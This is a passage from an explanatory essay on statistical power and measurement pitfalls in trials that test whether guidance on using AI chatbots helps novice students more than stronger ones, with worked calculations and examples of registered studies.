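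An effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error for a trial to have an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. This trial could therefore usually detect an average effect of 0.38 standard deviations, but a difference in effect between novices and stronger students would have to be about 0.76. Programmes meant to raise school achievement often have effects of 0.20 to 0.30 (Spybrook, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Learning From Cluster Randomized Trials in Education*). For this trial to usually detect it, the extra benefit to novices would have to be more than twice the whole effect of such a programme.

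Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, calculates the sample size needed to detect a difference between two groups' gains when that difference is half the average effect. If guidance raises scores by 0.38 on average, and novices gain 0.19 more than stronger students, a trial of 216 students has an 80% chance of detecting the average effect but only a 10% chance of detecting the difference. The difference is half as large as the average effect and its standard error is twice as large, so the trial would need 4² = 16 times as many students, or 3,456, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

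A significant result from the small trial would also be misleading. Only unusually large estimates reach significance, so in this example those that do would average about 0.65, more than three times the true difference of 0.19.

*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the number of students needed depends on the pattern of effects. If guidance raised novices' scores by 0.76 and did nothing for stronger students, 216 students would be enough to detect the difference. That number would probably also be enough to detect an expertise reversal as large as the one Tetzlaff and colleagues found, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. A trial of this size that finds no difference is therefore some evidence against a full reversal, but not against a smaller advantage for novices.

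*Empirical Estimates of Moderator Effects in Cluster Randomized Trials* examined 552 comparisons from five large evaluations in education and found some moderate to large differences, particularly by race and sex. Its estimates were less stable when one group was small. If only a fifth of the 216 students were novices, the smallest difference the trial could usually detect would rise from 0.76 to 0.95.

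A good pre-test predicts final scores and so removes some of the chance variation between students. If it explained half of that variation, the trial could usually detect a difference of 0.54. Using each student's exact pre-test score instead of splitting the class in half would add precision.

### What "no significant interaction" means

Researchers often report no significant interaction between guidance and prior knowledge, but this does not show that everyone gained equally. Even if the trial with 216 students had estimated a difference of exactly zero, the true difference could still plausibly be as large as 0.53 in favour of either the novices or the stronger students. The trial would need about 1,540 students to narrow that range to 0.2 either way.

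Many chatbot trials have fewer than 216 students once researchers divide them into groups. The wrong-feedback experiment by Steinbach and colleagues averaged 63 learners per group, so a comparison of two groups could usually detect a difference between novices and the rest only if it was at least about 1 standard deviation.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a treatment helped only one group of students because its effect was significant for them and not for the others. After the business task, Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away and asked everyone questions about the task. Among less educated participants, those who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, a statistically significant gain. Among more educated participants, the gain was 0.071 and not significant. But the two gains differed by 0.100, and chance alone would produce a difference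 at least that large about 40% of the time. The researchers rightly did not claim that the less educated group had gained more.

### Trials that assign whole classes

Schools often can't give guidance to only half a class, so researchers assign whole classes to receive it or not. Students in one class share a teacher and a timetable, which makes their scores more alike, so each extra student in the class adds less information. If the 216 students are in eight classes of 27, and 15% of the variation in scores is between classes, the standard error of the average effect rises from 0.14 to 0.30.

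Even a very large trial can be imprecise for this reason. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got them immediately and which got them a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.13. A simple trial that randomly assigned individual students would need only about 240 students for the same precision. The researchers say they had too little statistical power to tell which AI designs or settings worked better.

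Assigning whole classes harms estimates of *d* less. Spybrook, Kelcey and Dong (2016) explain in *Power for Detecting Treatment by Moderator Effects* that anything that raises or lowers a whole class's scores cancels out when researchers compare students within that class. A strict teacher who raises everyone's score by 5 points does not change the gap between Tom and Mara.

Some teachers, however, are better than others at helping weak students keep up, so the gap would differ between classes even without guidance. Dong, Spybrook and colleagues (2021) show in *Power Analyses for Moderator Effects With (Non)Randomly Varying Slopes* that the number of classes then limits how small a difference a trial can detect. If the gap varied across the eight classes with a standard deviation of 0.2, their formula implies that the researchers could usually detect a difference only if it were nearly 1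 standard deviation or larger. Adding classes would help more than adding students to the same eight classes.

### Measuring the wrong thing

A large trial can still give the wrong value of *d* if it measures prior knowledge or learning badly. Some researchers ask students to rate their own ability, as in the Toronto prompting trial. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students without AI rated their knowledge of the topic at 1.6 out of 10 before studying and 4.8 afterwards. Students with AI gave almost the same ratings, although they did better on the test.

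Poor measures of prior knowledge tend to hide differences in how much guidance helps novices and stronger students. Suppose guidance adds 0.5 standard deviations to novices' scores and 0.1 to stronger students', a difference of 0.4. If self-ratings put a quarter of each group in the wrong half, the supposed novices gain 0.4 on average and the others gain 0.2. The measured difference is then only 0.2, so a trial would need four times as many students to detect it.

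Family background and university rank are also poor substitutes for a pre-test, partly because they can affect results in other ways, such as through money or time to study. Yi and colleagues treated university rank and prior knowledge as separate traits.

A test that is too easy can make a gap seem to narrow. Suppose guidance would add 12 points for everyone, and without it novices score 60 and stronger students 92. With guidance, novices score 72, but stronger students can't score more than 100. The gap falls from 32 points to 28 although both groups learned equally. A test that is too hard can hide novices' progress, because they may learn something and still be unable to answer any of the questions. Researchers can check for these problems by counting the students who score near the top or bottom. In the Argentine experiment, 13% of less educated and 21% of more educated participants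 with AI scored near the maximum, so most still had room to do better.

Tests taken with a chatbot can also make a gap seem to narrow, because the chatbot supplies knowledge that weaker students lack. In Argentina, AI closed about three-quarters of the education gap while people could use it. On the questions without AI, the gap was 0.200 among people who had used the assistant and 0.300 among those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Those questions came right after the task and were about the same business, so they do not test lasting learning. The scores from the French workshop have the same problem. In the Toronto trial, students took the first two prompting tests at home, where they could use chatbots, so some may have had help writing their prompts.

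Dropout can raise novices' average score without anyone learning more. Suppose ten novices with guidance would average 50 on the final test. If two who would have scored 30 give up before it, the other eight average 55. Even if equal numbers leave the guided and unguided groups, one group may lose its weakest students and the other its strongest, so researchers should compare dropout among novices and stronger students separately within each group. Cruces and colleagues made this kind of check. Only 65% of eligible people finished their experiment, but completion rates were similar for both levels of education, with and without AI.

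Researchers can also find a difference by chance if they test many characteristics. If guidance affects everyone equally and they test ten unrelated characteristics, such as sex, age and first language, they have a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Gelman warns particularly against looking for such differences after a trial has found no average effect. Readers can more easily notice these extra tests if the researchers registered the pre-test and the comparison in advance.

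### A trial that would isolate guidance

The clearest test would have three groups: one with no chatbot, one with a chatbot alone and one with the same chatbot and guidance. Researchers would first test students' knowledge of the topic, then sort them into sets of three with similar scores and randomly assign one student from each set to each group. All three groups would study the same topic for the same length of time. Several weeks later, everyone would take a test without a chatbot.

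Comparing the guided and unguided chatbot groups gives the effect of guidance. Comparing the guided group with the group that had no chatbot shows whether guidance does more than offset any harm from the chatbot. For example, the gap between novices and stronger students might be 20 points without a chatbot, 26 with a chatbot alone and 21 with a chatbot and guidance. Guidance would have narrowed the gap by 5 points compared with unguided access, but novices would be no closer to their classmates than if nobody had used a chatbot.

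The trial would need about 1,570 students in each group, or 4,700 altogether, to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between how much guidance helped novices and how much it helped stronger students. A pre-test that explained half the variation in final scores would cut the total to about 2,350.

Some trials have already used these three groups. In one, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Franco and colleagues had 572 students at the University of Nottingham study Esperanto with web browsing only, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and brief written advice on learning with it. The advice led students to paste in fewer questions, but neither ChatGPT group did significantly better or worse than the browsing group on an exam without AI. Few of these students probably knew any Esperanto, so the trial provides little evidence about how novices compare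 with stronger students. In another trial, Bassner and colleagues assigned 452 programming students in Munich to a guided AI tutor, ChatGPT or no AI. Neither kind of AI raised scores on an unaided test, but the analysis included only 275 of the students.

A larger trial at Binghamton University in the United States is due to finish on 18 December 2026. Keskar and colleagues registered the plan in April (*From Autopilot to Co-Pilot*, 2026). They aim to recruit 1,000 students, who will learn basic economics in a lab and take a closed-book exam.

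| Group | Planned students |
|---|---|
| No AI | 400 |
| ChatGPT | 200 |
| ChatGPT and training | 200 |
| ChatGPT, training and a bonus for good prompts | 200 |

The training is a ten-minute video that encourages students to use AI alongside their own effort. It teaches them to give the chatbot a role and context, break problems into steps, and ask for examples and practice problems. Students then practise improving weak prompts. The researchers will also use chat records to measure how often students paste in questions, to see whether the training changed students' habits as well as their exam scores.

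The plan comes close to the ideal comparison, but it measures prior knowledge less directly. The researchers balance the groups using an index of college grades, admissions test scores, high-school economics and students' ratings of their own economics ability. The public registration lists no economics test beforehand and no delayed exam. The trial may also be too small to show who benefits most from the training. With 200 students in each group, comparing students who use ChatGPT with and without training would usually detect a difference in benefit between less and better prepared students only if it were at least about 0.56 standard deviations. If the researchers recruit only 500 students, their fallback target, that minimum rises to 0.79.
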